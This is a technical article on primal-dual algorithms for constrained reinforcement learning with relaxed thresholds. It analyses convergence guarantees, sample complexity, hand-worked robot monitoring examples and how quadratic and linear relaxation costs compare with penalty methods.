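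The next iteration reuses the gradients from step 2, so each iteration needs only one new policy evaluation. (The listing in the appendix maximizes over $\lambda$ in the multiplier step. This must be a misprint, since the multiplier step in ResPG-PD and the proof both minimize.)

In the robot example, one can calculate the effect exactly because every update is linear away from the bounds. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and a step size of 0.1, ResPG-PD spirals away from the equilibrium by about 0.7% per iteration until a projection stops it. With the same step size, ResOPG-PD spirals inward by about 2% per iteration.

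ResPG-PD also settles if its step size is below about 0.05. With a fixed threshold of 3 and no relaxation, the corresponding method spirals outward at every step size. The relaxation cost therefore damps the oscillation even without optimism, because the threshold loosens when the multiplier is high.

The earlier paper on fixed thresholds, *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, deliberately used this kind of damping. One of its two methods adds an entropy term to the policy's objective and $\tau\lambda^2/2$ to the Lagrangian. In the resilient problem, choosing the best $\xi$ for each $\lambda$ adds $\lambda^2/(4\alpha)$, which is the same term with $\tau = 1/(2\alpha)$. This term is the intended compromise in the resilient problem, but it distorts the fixed-threshold problem and has to be kept small there. ResPG-PD gets less damping than it would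 if $\xi$ were always at its best value, because $\xi$ moves in small steps and lags behind.

### A guarantee on the latest iterate

For ResOPG-PD, Ding and colleagues prove that the latest iterate itself converges. Besides strict feasibility of the joint problem, Theorem 4 needs four conditions:

- The relaxation cost is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as much as some quadratic, and its gradient changes at a bounded rate. The quadratic cost meets both requirements.
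- The agent has a positive probability of starting in every state.
- All optimal policies spend the same share of discounted time in each state.
- The step size is below a bound $\eta_{\max}$.

Let $\pi^\star$, $\xi^\star$ and $\lambda^\star$ be the optimal solutions nearest to the current iterate, and let $d^\star(s)$ be the share of discounted time that an optimal policy spends in state $s$. Then

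$$\frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)}\sum_s d^\star(s)\,\big\|\hat\pi_t(\cdot\mid s) - \pi^\star(\cdot\mid s)\big\|^2 + \frac12\big\|\hat\xi_t - \xi^\star\big\|^2 + \frac12\big\|\hat\lambda_t - \lambda^\star\big\|^2 = O\!\left(\frac1t\right).$$

The condition on starting states makes every $d^\star(s)$ positive, so the sum covers the policy at every state. The squared distance falls as $1/t$, so the distance and the errors in the values fall as $1/\sqrt{t}$. Reaching an accuracy of $\epsilon$ therefore takes order $1/\epsilon^2$ iterations. ResPG-PD has the same order, but here it holds for a single policy that one can deploy.

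With fixed thresholds, the optimistic method converges at a linear rate, meaning the squared distance to the solution shrinks by at least a constant factor per iteration. This factor depends on the problem and may be close to 1. The proof for the resilient version does not establish this rate because of one inequality, which relates an iterate's distance from the solution to how much changing either the primal or the dual variables could still improve their respective objectives.

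For the policy and the multipliers, this possible gain is at least proportional to the distance, because the Lagrangian is linear in the occupancy measure and in $\lambda$. For the relaxation, strong convexity only makes it proportional to the squared distance. An error of 0.1 in $\xi$ may leave a possible gain of only about 0.01. With $D_t$ for the squared distance (plus a small correction), the progress per iteration changes from

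$$D_{t+1} \le D_t - c\,D_{t+1} \qquad\text{to}\qquad D_{t+1} \le D_t - c\,D_{t+1}^2 .$$

With $c = 0.1$, the second inequality guarantees a reduction of nearly 10% when $D_t = 1$, but only 0.1% when $D_t = 0.01$. This slowdown yields the $1/t$ rate.

The slower rate may be due to the proof rather than the algorithm. The inequality divides the possible gain by the diameter of the whole domain, even when the iterate is already near the solution, so the bound loses a power of the distance. In the robot example, ResOPG-PD converges linearly, at the 2% per iteration calculated above.

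### Where the guarantees stop

The theorem allows only very small step sizes. For the robot, with one state and two actions, the formula for $\eta_{\max}$ gives at most about 0.0005. The bound shrinks further with more actions, a discount factor nearer to 1, or a less even starting distribution. In their experiments, Ding and colleagues ran ResOPG-PD with step sizes between 0.005 and 0.2, all above what the theorem allows, so the convergence they observed is evidence about the algorithm but doesn't test the theorem.

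Both theorems measure violation against the relaxed thresholds. By this measure, the robot with a nominal threshold of 8 and $\alpha = 0.2$ ends with no violation, although its utility value is 4.17 below the nominal threshold. The guarantees cover how well the algorithms solve the joint problem, while the relaxation cost alone determines how far the solution is from the nominal thresholds.

Corollary 3, which translates Theorem 4 into values, is too strong for the quadratic cost. It states that the distance between $\hat\xi_t$ and $V_g^{\hat\pi_t}$ falls below $\epsilon$, so every relaxed constraint ends up tight, but the proof assumes that all of them are tight at the optimum. Suppose the robot has a patrol threshold of 3 with $\alpha = 1$, and must also reach a delivery value of 2. The optimal policy has a delivery value of 6.39, so the second constraint has a multiplier of zero and stays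 at $\xi_2 = 0$, leaving a gap of 4.39 that never disappears.

The assumption does hold for a strongly convex cost that never increases with $\xi$, as the formal definition of the equilibrium requires. Under such a cost, the designer benefits from tightening a slack constraint until it binds. For the quadratic cost, the useful half of the corollary still holds. The optimal policy meets the relaxed constraints, so the latest policy violates them by at most order $\epsilon$.

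The most restrictive assumption is that the algorithm has access to every value exactly. The preprint specifies finite sets of states and actions, and each update needs the true Q-value of every state-action pair. An agent that learns from experience has only noisy estimates, and a neural network adds further error. Ding and colleagues leave sampling and function approximation to future work. The earlier paper covers approximate policies for fixed thresholds, with convergence up to the approximation error.

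### What a sampled version would have to prove

The order $1/\epsilon^2$ in both theorems refers to the number of iterations, which is different from sample complexity, the number of observations an agent needs. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) lists the two separately when it compares primal-dual methods whose last iterate converges.

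Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, bounded the sample complexity for $d$ fixed thresholds. Their algorithm has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state-action pair. It estimates the transition probabilities from these samples and then solves the estimated CMDP with a primal-dual loop. If the policy may miss each threshold by $\epsilon$, the number of samples is of order

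$$\frac{d\,|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. If it must meet every threshold exactly, the order is

$$\frac{d^3\,|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^5\epsilon^2\zeta^2},$$

where $\zeta$ is the largest margin by which some policy can satisfy all constraints at once. With two constraints, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\zeta = 0.5$, the second expression is 1,600 times the first. Buckley and colleagues suspect that $d^3$ is more than necessary.

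The margin matters because the algorithm has to aim above the thresholds to allow for errors in its estimates. Each unit of tightening lowers the reward by the multiplier, which can be as large as about $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)$. The tightening must therefore be small, which requires accurate estimates. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) finds the same $1/\zeta^2$ factor for the long-run average reward with one constraint, and proves a lower bound showing that no algorithm can avoid it in general.

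A resilient algorithm might avoid the difficulty caused by a small $\zeta$. It can lower $\xi$ slightly to cover its estimation errors, which raises the relaxation cost by about $\lambda$ per unit. At the equilibrium, $\lambda = -2\alpha\xi$, which is at most $2\alpha/(1-\gamma)$ however thin the margin of the nominal thresholds is. If the fixed-threshold argument carries over, the problem would be hard to learn when $\alpha$ is large, rather than when $\zeta$ is small.

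Carrying it over is not routine, because the policies depend on the same samples used to evaluate them. Buckley and colleagues deal with this by restricting the multipliers to a grid and adding a little noise to the reward, so that each grid point has one clearly best policy. They then need accurate estimates only for a finite list of policies. ResPG-PD and ResOPG-PD reach their policies through many small steps, and each policy depends on all earlier updates, so there is no such list.

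The algorithm of Buckley and colleagues also returns a random mixture of its iterates, which is the kind of output Theorem 3's guarantee covers. Extending Theorem 4 to sampled estimates would require showing that estimation errors do not restart the oscillation that the prediction step suppresses.

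## What the relaxation cost decides: the experiments and the comparison with penalties

Ding and colleagues tested their algorithms on three problems, each with $\gamma = 0.9$, a uniformly random starting state and nominal thresholds that no policy can meet. They used the quadratic cost $\alpha\|\xi\|^2$ throughout. All three problems have few enough states to evaluate a policy exactly, so the tests don't show how the algorithms perform with noisy samples or neural networks.

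### A random problem with a known answer

The first problem has 20 states and 5 actions, random transition probabilities, rewards between 0 and 1, and a utility between −1 and 1. A linear program over occupancy measures gave 5.56 as the highest attainable utility value. Ding and colleagues required at least 8, so every policy falls short by at least 2.44. They also solved the joint problem with a quadratic program to get an optimum for comparison.

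With a step size of 0.2, ResOPG-PD converged to this optimum for $\alpha = 0.03$, 0.2 and 1. ResPG-PD converged for the two larger values but oscillated at 0.03. A higher $\alpha$ led to less relaxation, as expected from the equilibrium condition. Ding and colleagues used only one random seed, so this is a sanity check on a single random problem and doesn't show how often ResPG-PD oscillates in general.

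A short calculation suggests why it failed only at the smallest $\alpha$. Suppose the policy has settled and only $\xi$ and $\lambda$ are still moving. For $\alpha \le 1$, each iteration then multiplies their distance from equilibrium by about

$$\sqrt{1 - 2\alpha\eta + \eta^2},$$

which is below 1 only if $\eta < 2\alpha$. With $\eta = 0.2$, the dividing line is $\alpha = 0.1$. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the distance shrinks by 2% per iteration, and at 0.03 it grows by 1.4%.

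### Monitoring three locations

In the second problem, a robot moves between locations $S_0$, $S_1$ and $S_2$. From $S_0$ it must go to $S_1$ or $S_2$, and from either of those it can stay or return to $S_0$. Each step earns a reward of 1 at $S_0$, 1 unit of the first utility at $S_1$, or 1.2 units of the second utility at $S_2$. The nominal thresholds are 7 and 9, and $\alpha = 0.1$. Ding and colleagues report that both algorithms relaxed the two thresholds by different amounts and avoided the extremes of always returning to $S_0$ and never returning. ResPG-PD oscillated, while the last policy of ResOPG-PD was nearly optimal.

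These parameters are enough to find the optimum by hand. The numbers below come from that calculation, not from the paper.

The robot has 10 units of discounted time. The first threshold takes 7 of them and the second takes $9/1.2 = 7.5$, so together they need 14.5. Either threshold would be attainable alone, since the robot can reach 9.03 at $S_1$ or 10.84 at $S_2$. Whatever time the relaxed thresholds leave over goes to $S_0$:

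$$V^\star(\xi) = 10 - (7+\xi_1) - \frac{9+\xi_2}{1.2} = -4.5 - \xi_1 - \frac{\xi_2}{1.2}.$$

The multipliers are therefore 1 and $1/1.2$, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the rule $\xi_i = -\lambda_i/(2\alpha)$ gives $\xi = (-5, -4.17)$. The thresholds fall to 2 and 4.83, and the reward value is 3.97. The first threshold loosens more because a unit of utility at $S_1$ takes more time.

The formula stops applying when the robot cannot divide its time as required. Its reward value is at least 0.33 because it starts at $S_0$ a third of the time, and at most 4.91 because it has to leave $S_0$ after every visit. The smallest relaxation that restores feasibility, measured by squared size, is about $(-2.85, -2.38)$. The equilibrium relaxation stays at this value for every $\alpha$ from about 0.175 upward, and the robot never returns to $S_0$. For every $\alpha$ below about 0.09, the robot collects the maximum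 reward of 4.91, and the relaxation stays at about $(-5.55, -4.63)$ because loosening the constraints further would not increase the reward.

All the compromises between these extremes lie within a factor of two in $\alpha$. The value 0.1 is in this range, but a designer who guessed 0.05 or 0.2 would get one of the extremes. The useful values of $\alpha$ in the one-state warehouse example also depended on a slope that nobody knows before training.

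### A larger grid and its baseline

The third problem sets the same task on a 10 × 10 grid, where the robot moves one cell at a time and must monitor three circular areas. The thresholds and the values per step are unchanged, but the robot now also spends time traveling. With $\alpha = 0.08$, ResOPG-PD produced a policy under which the robot divides its time among the three areas. In the small problem, the same $\alpha$ would already give the maximum reward, so a good value of $\alpha$ does not necessarily transfer between similar tasks.

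This is the only experiment with a non-resilient baseline, which is ResOPG-PD without the relaxation update. The baseline's policy neglected $S_0$, the rewarded area, and earned less reward than the resilient policy. Because the two methods are otherwise the same, the comparison isolates the effect of relaxing the constraints. But the baseline is weak, since without relaxation the multipliers keep growing until the reward hardly matters. A penalty method would be the obvious choice for a stronger baseline because it can also trade utility against reward.

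### The quadratic cost is a penalty on shortfalls

The joint problem can do without $\xi$. For a fixed policy, the best relaxation is the smallest one that the policy satisfies. If the policy meets threshold $i$, then $\xi_i = 0$. Otherwise $\xi_i$ is minus the shortfall, $-(b_i - V_{u_i}^\pi)$. Putting this into the objective gives

$$\max_\pi\; V_r^\pi - \alpha\sum_i \big[b_i - V_{u_i}^\pi\big]_+^2 .$$

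This is the classical quadratic penalty method, which usually leaves some violation at any finite $\alpha$. That is why the resilient equilibrium loosens even attainable constraints whenever they limit the reward.

Hounie and colleagues argue that resilience differs from adding penalties to the objective. That is true of penalties with fixed weights, where the objective is $V_r^\pi + \sum_i w_i V_{u_i}^\pi$. In the monitoring problem, the weights that match the optimal multipliers are 1 and 0.83. With these weights, a step is worth 1 at every location, so all policies tie with a combined value of 10. If the designer raises either weight slightly, the best policy goes to an extreme. The squared penalty selects the division 2 and 4.83 because each further unit of shortfall adds a larger penalty than the last.

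Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make the same distinction in *Position*. They argue against fixed weights for non-negotiable requirements, but exempt classical methods that penalize only violations.

The penalty form also suggests a simpler algorithm. The gradient of the penalized objective is that of ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r + \sum_i 2\alpha\,\big[b_i - V_{u_i}^\pi\big]_+\, u_i ,$$

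where the weights are recomputed for the current policy. At the monitoring optimum, the shortfalls of 5 and 4.17 give weights of 1 and 0.83, the same as the multipliers. An algorithm could measure the shortfalls, set the weights and take a policy step, without storing $\xi$ or $\lambda$. Nothing in this version minimizes against the policy, so with small steps it should not spiral. Ding and colleagues did not test it, and it is hard to say from their experiments what the primal-dual machinery adds when values are exact.

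Multipliers are still worth keeping when the data is sampled, because they accumulate shortfalls over many iterations. A weight computed from the latest estimate of the shortfall would jump with every noisy batch. Multipliers also let the designer relax some constraints and hold others fixed in the same run, which a finite quadratic penalty can't do.

### What relaxation does to the multipliers

One can also eliminate $\xi$ from the Lagrangian, which leaves the damping term $\|\lambda\|^2/(4\alpha)$ in the dual problem. The multiplier update then becomes

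$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \Big[\Big(1 - \frac{\eta}{2\alpha}\Big)\lambda_i + \eta\,\big(b_i - V_{u_i}^\pi\big)\Big]_+ .$$

Each update shrinks the multiplier by a fixed fraction, then adds the shortfall. If the shortfall persists, the multiplier settles at $2\alpha$ times the shortfall, whereas an ordinary multiplier would grow without bound.

Later work on neural networks uses this form. Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026), in *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, require each layer of a transformer to reduce the expected loss by a set fraction from the previous layer. A network may not be able to do this at every layer, so they relax the constraints with a quadratic cost. In their code, this amounts to weight decay on the multipliers, the same shrinking that engineers routinely apply to network weights.

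The reason to eliminate the relaxation is stronger in *Every Sample Counts*, which imposes a constraint on every training example of a language model. Its training method adds a further quadratic term to the Lagrangian to handle non-convexity. The relaxation then appears only as a penalty on the squared multipliers and a rescaling, so the algorithm need not optimize a separate relaxation for each example.

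In the random problem, ResPG-PD oscillated more when $\alpha$ was small, even though the term $\|\lambda\|^2/(4\alpha)$, which might be expected to reduce oscillation, is largest there. This happened because $\xi$ lags behind its best value. With $\alpha = 0.03$ and $\eta = 0.2$, each iteration closes only a fraction $2\alpha\eta$, or 1.2%, of the gap. Eliminating $\xi$ removes the delay, but the shrinking step then needs $\eta < 4\alpha$ to be stable.

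### Linear costs and capped multipliers

A linear cost charges the same price $\kappa$ for every unit of loosening:

$$h(\xi) = \kappa\sum_i |\xi_i|, \qquad \xi_i \le 0 .$$

As long as $\lambda_i < \kappa$, the relaxation cost outweighs the gain from loosening constraint $i$, so $\xi_i$ stays at zero. If $\lambda_i$ were greater than $\kappa$, unlimited loosening would make the dual objective infinite, so the multiplier cannot exceed $\kappa$. An attainable constraint keeps its nominal threshold exactly if $\kappa$ is higher than its multiplier without relaxation.

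Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026), in *Everywhere Learning*, prove this equivalence for learning problems with a constraint at every data point. Restricting the multipliers to at most $\kappa$ gives exactly the dual of the problem with a linear relaxation cost, so an implementation only has to clip each multiplier after its update. In one illustration, a polynomial must pass within a set distance of every noisy sample from a sine wave. Clipping the multipliers at 1.3 loosened the requirement at a small fraction of the samples and gave a smoother curve that generalized better.

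In federated learning, where many clients train one model without pooling their data, an earlier method clipped the multipliers of clients with unusually hard constraints. Hounie and colleagues called this a heuristic and replaced it with a quadratic relaxation. The theorem implies that the heuristic was already a resilient method, with a linear relaxation cost whose slope was the clipping value.

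The two costs distribute the shortfall differently. The table below extends the hand calculation for the monitoring problem, where the designer asked for 7 at $S_1$ and 9 at $S_2$.

| Relaxation cost | Utility value at $S_1$ | Utility value at $S_2$ | Reward value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, $\alpha$ below 0.09 | 1.45 | 4.37 | 4.91 |
| Quadratic, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 2.00 | 4.83 | 3.97 |
| Quadratic, $\alpha$ above 0.175 | 4.15 | 6.62 | 0.33 |
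| Linear, $\kappa$ below 0.83 | 0.33 | 5.71 | 4.91 |
| Linear, $\kappa$ between 0.83 and 1 | 0.33 | 9.00 | 2.17 |
| Linear, $\kappa$ above 1 | 2.04 | 9.00 | 0.46 |

The quadratic cost relaxes the thresholds at both locations, and the outcome changes smoothly with $\alpha$ between 0.09 and 0.175. Once $\kappa$ exceeds 0.83, the linear cost leaves the threshold at $S_2$ unchanged and puts the entire shortfall on $S_1$, so it suits a designer who would rather drop one requirement than weaken all of them. With the linear cost, the outcome jumps as $\kappa$ passes 0.83 and 1.

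A designer could also add the two costs, giving $h(\xi) = \sum_i(\kappa|\xi_i| + \alpha\xi_i^2)$. If constraints can only be loosened, each one stays at its nominal threshold until its multiplier $\lambda_i$ exceeds $\kappa$, and then loosens by $(\lambda_i - \kappa)/(2\alpha)$. This would avoid needlessly relaxing constraints with small multipliers, while those with larger multipliers would still loosen gradually as their multipliers grow.

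### Does choosing α replace choosing thresholds?

One objection to the approach is that the designer, who didn't know which thresholds to set, now doesn't know which $\alpha$ to set. Ramirez and colleagues make this complaint about fixed weights, and much of it applies to $\alpha$ too. A weight sets a trade-off rather than a level, so reaching a particular level takes trial and error. In an example they reproduce from earlier work, finding a weight that set at least half of a network's parameters to zero took seven full training runs. A designer who wants a utility value of exactly 3 at $S_1$ would have to search over $\alpha$ in the same way.

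Later applications do search for good settings. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues used grid search to choose the relaxation coefficient for their video experiments, together with the step sizes and the required reduction per layer. Hounie, Porras-Valenzuela and Ribeiro (2024), in *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, limited a forecaster's error at each future time step and learned the relaxations from mini-batches of data, using eight network architectures and nine datasets. These experiments went well beyond small problems with exact values. But they still tried six nominal error limits in each setting and reported the best, so they still had to choose thresholds despite the relaxation.

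The best reply is that a relaxation cost can be easier to state than an attainable threshold. The marginal cost at a shortfall of $s$ is $2\alpha s$, so a designer who would give up one unit of reward value to recover one unit of utility once the shortfall reaches 5 should choose $\alpha = 1/(2\times 5) = 0.1$. The designer can make this choice without knowing the transition probabilities or what is feasible. A separate $\alpha_i$ for each constraint lets the designer treat some shortfalls as more important than others. The chosen cost may lead to an extreme outcome, as it easily does in the monitoring problem, but that outcome follows from the designer's stated preferences. The argument fails when the designer has no such preference and picks $\alpha$ by looking at the results.

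The method still has some practical advantages over searching through thresholds. With two constraints and ten candidate levels for each, a full search would take 100 constrained training runs, many of them infeasible. Sweeping over ten values of a single $\alpha$ takes ten runs, all of which have a solution. The policy step also remains ordinary reinforcement learning.

From the multipliers at the end of a run, the designer can see where a change in the specification would matter most, but not whether the nominal thresholds were attainable. If the monitoring robot had thresholds of 3 and 4, which it can meet together, and $\alpha = 1$, the multipliers would again be 1 and 0.83. Ramirez and colleagues point out that an ordinary multiplier that never stops growing is a useful sign of an infeasible constraint. Relaxation stops this growth, so the designer loses that sign.

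The objection is much stronger for hard limits. *Every Sample Counts* trains a language model to refuse harmful requests while staying close to a helpful reference model. When every example had a constraint and none was relaxed, a classifier judged 96% of the model's responses to a separate set of safety prompts harmless. Relaxing the constraints lowered this to 77%, and then to 60% when the relaxation cost was reduced. The relaxed models stayed closer to the helpful reference, but relaxation had, by design, traded away safety that was attainable without it.

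The losses can also fall on a few people. In the federated experiments, Hounie and colleagues found larger relaxations for clients whose data contained more of the rare classes, because equal performance was hardest to achieve for them. They then ranked the clients by accuracy, with and without relaxation, and compared the results at each rank. In one setting with clothing images, relaxation raised accuracy at 92% of the ranks, by at most 4.8 percentage points, but the largest drop was 23.3 points. If the constraint is there to protect those clients, it should not be loosened just because it is hard to meet.
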